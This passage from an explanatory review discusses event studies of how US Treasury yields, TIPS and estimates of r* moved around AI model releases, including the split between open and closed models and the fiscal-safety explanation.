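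This makes one interpretation of Andrews and Farboodi's earlier work much less likely. The September 2025 version used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had expected yields to move unusually far in both directions, since some releases would impress investors and others would disappoint them. Instead, yields moved by ordinary amounts, but mostly downwards. They concluded that investors had lowered their growth forecasts, or saw less chance of either "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (an end to scarcity).

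That left open whether investors thought AI was progressing too slowly, or that it was progressing quickly but would do little for growth. If slow progress had disappointed them, yields should have fallen most around the slower releases, but they fell most around the faster ones. The 2026 version therefore gives more weight to explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields, but doesn't choose between them.

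None of those explanations makes clear why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" news may not have been bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability still rose by half a percentage point on average around the slower releases, compared with 1.3 points around the faster ones. The evidence is thin, because forecasters had put the probability above 95% by autumn 2023, and almost all the later changes are close to zero.

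### How large a change in beliefs would this require?

The formula for turning yields into probabilities converts a fall of 10 basis points in the ten-year yield into a fall of about one percentage point in the chance of a takeoff within ten years. Andrews and Farboodi calculate this more carefully using forward rates, which are the rates investors can lock in today for loans that start later. They look at loans that start in ten years, in case AI takes that long to affect growth.

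They find that these real forward rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. In the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + δ + γg, a fall of that size could come from a 0.098-point drop in δ, here the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. It could also come from a 0.049-point drop in expected growth, g, if γ is 2. The 2025 version put the fall in δ at 0.208 points per release, about twice as much.

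Forward rates fell by about the same amount whether the loan ended 11 or 20 years from now. Greater uncertainty about growth should have made them fall more for loans that end later, because when people are unsure of the growth rate, their uncertainty about consumption builds up over time.

Forward rates alone can't separate slower growth from a lower chance of doom or bliss, but comparing ordinary bonds with TIPS helps a little. Both would be worthless after an extreme outcome, so a change in its probability should move their prices by the same proportion. Long-term ordinary bonds rose more than TIPS, though this result is only marginally significant. Investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps inflation in the distant future.

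Thirty drops of 0.049 points add up to 1.47 points, so expected growth of 2% a year would have fallen to about 0.5% during three years of rapid AI progress. If the change was in δ instead, the total is 2.93 points, and investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, which amounts to a 59% chance within thirty years. Without that chance, the 30-year real yield in January 2023 would have been about −1.5% instead of 1.42%.

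Andrews and Farboodi accept that these estimates may seem surprisingly large, and they doubt the assumptions behind them, particularly that people can insure against every risk. The totals are also harder to defend than the estimate for a single release, because multiplying the average by thirty counts many days more than once. Thirty windows contain 1,800 daily changes, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days.

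### Does AI make US government debt safer?

So far, the argument has treated repayment as certain. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that US government bonds are no longer as safe as officials assume, and that investors sell them when they get bad news about the budget. He, Kung and Paron apply this idea to AI releases in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the government collects more tax and can repay its debts more easily, so investors should accept a lower yield.

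The numbers come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity grows by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but spends only $43 billion less on programmes such as pensions and health care. Faster growth likewise raises revenue by much more than spending. Tax revenue rises slightly faster than incomes because people move into higher tax brackets, while pensions already being paid rise only with prices.

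Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4%, even after allowing for the higher real interest rates that faster growth would bring. They say yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors took full account of this. (The post also gives a figure of 101, but 70 fits a 4% price increase better because US debt has an average life of about six years.) With half a percentage point of extra growth, government debt would be about 124% of output in 2055 instead of 172%.

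This explanation is attractive partly because it needs only small changes in beliefs. Around the 17 releases studied, the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days and by 9.0 over fifteen. On the study's scale, a fall of 9 basis points means that investors raised their growth forecasts by about 0.013 percentage points per release, or 0.22 points over all 17. The CBO already assumes that AI will add 0.1 points a year to growth, according to KfW (2026), a report by the German state development bank.

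But the scale also implies that half a point of extra growth would lower yields by about 3.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Chow and colleagues found that across countries, real yields tend to rise when people expect faster growth. Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that the government will run deficits worth $12.5 trillion in today's money over the next thirty years, so the whole value of its debt depends on surpluses after 2055. Congress may also give the gains away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

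AI may also improve the budget less than faster growth alone would suggest. Economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could cut US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that its side effects could cancel more than half of this (reported in Bove 2026). For example, workers who lost their jobs would need support, and people who lived longer would collect pensions for longer.

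Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that investors had come to see US debt as safer. Credit default swaps pay out if a borrower defaults, so their price should fall when default looks less likely. The price of five-year swaps on US government debt showed no clear pattern around releases, even though five-year yields fell. If government bonds had become safer and corporate bonds had not, the gap between their yields should also have widened on good news about AI. Instead, it narrowed slightly around the faster releases, though not by a statistically significant amount, and widened around the slower ones.

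These results count against the idea that investors worry less about outright default. They are weaker evidence about inflation, which a government that borrows in its own currency might use to reduce the real value of its debts. Lustig, Kung and Paron attribute 39 of their 101 basis points to lower expected inflation and 44 to a lower term premium, and default swap prices would not reflect either change. But inflation expectations did not clearly fall around the faster releases, except at the longest maturities. Corporate spreads are hard to interpret because AI news may also make companies safer or riskier.

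Even if the fiscal explanation is right, safer government debt could not keep interest rates low during explosive growth. It can only remove the premium that investors now charge for fiscal risk, which is far smaller than the rise in rates that the Ramsey rule predicts.

Other explanations do not depend on the government's finances. In Maresca's 2026 model, lenders expect AI to make them poorer, and in Caballero's, rich owners of capital save much of their income from AI. Firms might also postpone investment until better AI arrives, which would reduce borrowing for now.

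### Open and closed models

Almost all the releases on the main list are closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares 24 closed releases with 23 open ones, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

He finds that yields moved in opposite directions. These are the changes from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it:

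| | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year government bonds | Down 13–18 basis points | Up 11–15 | 27–30 |
| 30-year TIPS | Down 7–10 | Up 7–9 | 15–18 |

Across all 47 models, the average effect was close to zero. If that is right, AI releases as a whole may not have changed investors' expectations much, and there is little need to explain why growth forecasts would have fallen so much.

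The rise in yields around open releases is the less certain part of the result. Its p-values are between 0.04 and 0.08 for ordinary 30-year bonds, and between 0.08 and 0.19 for TIPS. Björkegren's window covers only five days on each side of a release, which makes the rise hard to distinguish from the normal drift in yields. The difference between open and closed releases is much more robust. He also checked other possible explanations for the difference, including how good the models were, how far they lagged behind the best one available, and whether a Chinese company had made them, but none mattered as much as whether the model was open.

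Open and closed models use similar technology, so AI's capabilities alone don't easily explain why yields respond differently to them. If better AI makes government debt safer, a powerful open model should help too. The pattern fits better with a concern about who benefits. A closed model may concentrate profits in a few companies and leave many lenders worse off, as in Maresca's economic model, while an open one may spread the gains more widely. Björkegren suggests that open models may instead encourage many more firms to borrow and invest. He doesn't rule out that the release dates coincided with other events that moved yields.

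He found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back, which seems to contradict the split between faster and slower releases. But the comparison mixes open and closed models, so the effects would cancel if good news lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open. When he separated open and closed models, the estimates pointed that way but were extremely imprecise.

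### AI news and the rise in r*

Estimates of the natural rate of interest, r*, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and many economists attribute the rise to either government debt or AI. Christensen and Rudebusch tested these explanations by adding up the changes in r* around news about each.

Christensen and Rudebusch use four statistical models to remove the term premium from TIPS yields. Two of the models also remove a premium for bonds that are hard to sell. The remainder is the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years from now, which serves as a daily estimate of r*. They then add up the changes in this estimate over three-day windows, each running from the day before the news to the day after.

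| Days included | Average change in r*, in basis points | Range across the four estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All days, from the low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025 | +116 | +96 to +147 |
| Around 52 pieces of news about the government's budget | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Around 26 AI release dates | −28 | −35 to −23 |
| Around meetings of the Federal Reserve | −23 | −39 to −6 |

Budget news therefore accounts for about a fifth of the rise in r*. AI releases lowered r*, so they can't explain any of it. Christensen and Rudebusch included Fed meetings because nearly all of the long decline in US yields before 2020 happened in the few days around those meetings. They thought investors might be waiting for the Fed before reacting to news about AI or the budget, but yields have fallen around Fed meetings since 2020, so the meetings don't explain the rise either. On all other days combined, r*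 must have risen by roughly 140 basis points, and nobody has shown why.

Over the same three-day windows around AI releases, the real yield for years six to ten fell by a total of about 63 basis points (−0.84 a day over 75 days), compared with 28 for r*. More than half of the fall therefore came from the premiums that investors charge rather than from their expectations of future interest rates. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a calculation based on the Ramsey rule overstates how much investors revised their growth expectations. They are also partly consistent with the fiscal explanation, which predicts a lower term premium but does not account for the fall in r*.

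### Do the studies conflict?

All three studies find that yields fell around closed releases. Christensen and Rudebusch consider their results broadly consistent with the others, but they criticise the long windows. They argue that investors with money at stake react quickly, and that a window of several weeks picks up unrelated news that researchers can't fully adjust for. Their own three-day windows miss any reaction to leaks more than a day before a release. The two methods have opposite weaknesses, so it is reassuring that both show falls.

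The agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks. The studies use the same bond market over the same three years, and Christensen and Rudebusch took their list of AI dates from Andrews and Farboodi. If something unrelated to AI happened to lower yields around those dates, it would distort all of their results. None of the studies covers a release from 2026.

Dating the releases also involves judgment. Christensen and Rudebusch moved the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 30, 2025 to December 11, 2024, using Google's own records. Andrews and Farboodi dated Grok 1.5 to March 28, 2024 in the 2025 version of their paper but to May 15 in the 2026 version. One wrong date hardly affects an average of thirty releases, but the conclusions depend on which companies' models are included. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the faster releases,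 but the result was less significant. With Björkegren's longer list of open models, the average fall disappears. The studies therefore agree on closed models but disagree on AI releases in general.

Falling yields around releases are compatible with a rising r*. The windows in Christensen and Rudebusch's study cover only 75 of about 1,430 trading days, and AI could have pushed rates up on the other days. Investors also learn about AI from company results, rumours and announcements of new data centres, which need not coincide with a release.

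AI is most likely to raise bond yields through borrowing by AI companies. Dallas Fed (2026) research estimates that AI-related bond sales by companies with good credit ratings will total about $300 billion for the year, and that such borrowing could add long-term debt to the market equal to as much as an eighth of what the US government adds. In May 2026, 30-year yields reached their highest level since 2007, and analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributed the rise partly to AI investment, along with inflation and changing expectations about the Fed. An event study of model releases would miss most of the effect of this borrowing, because companies sell bonds throughout the year.
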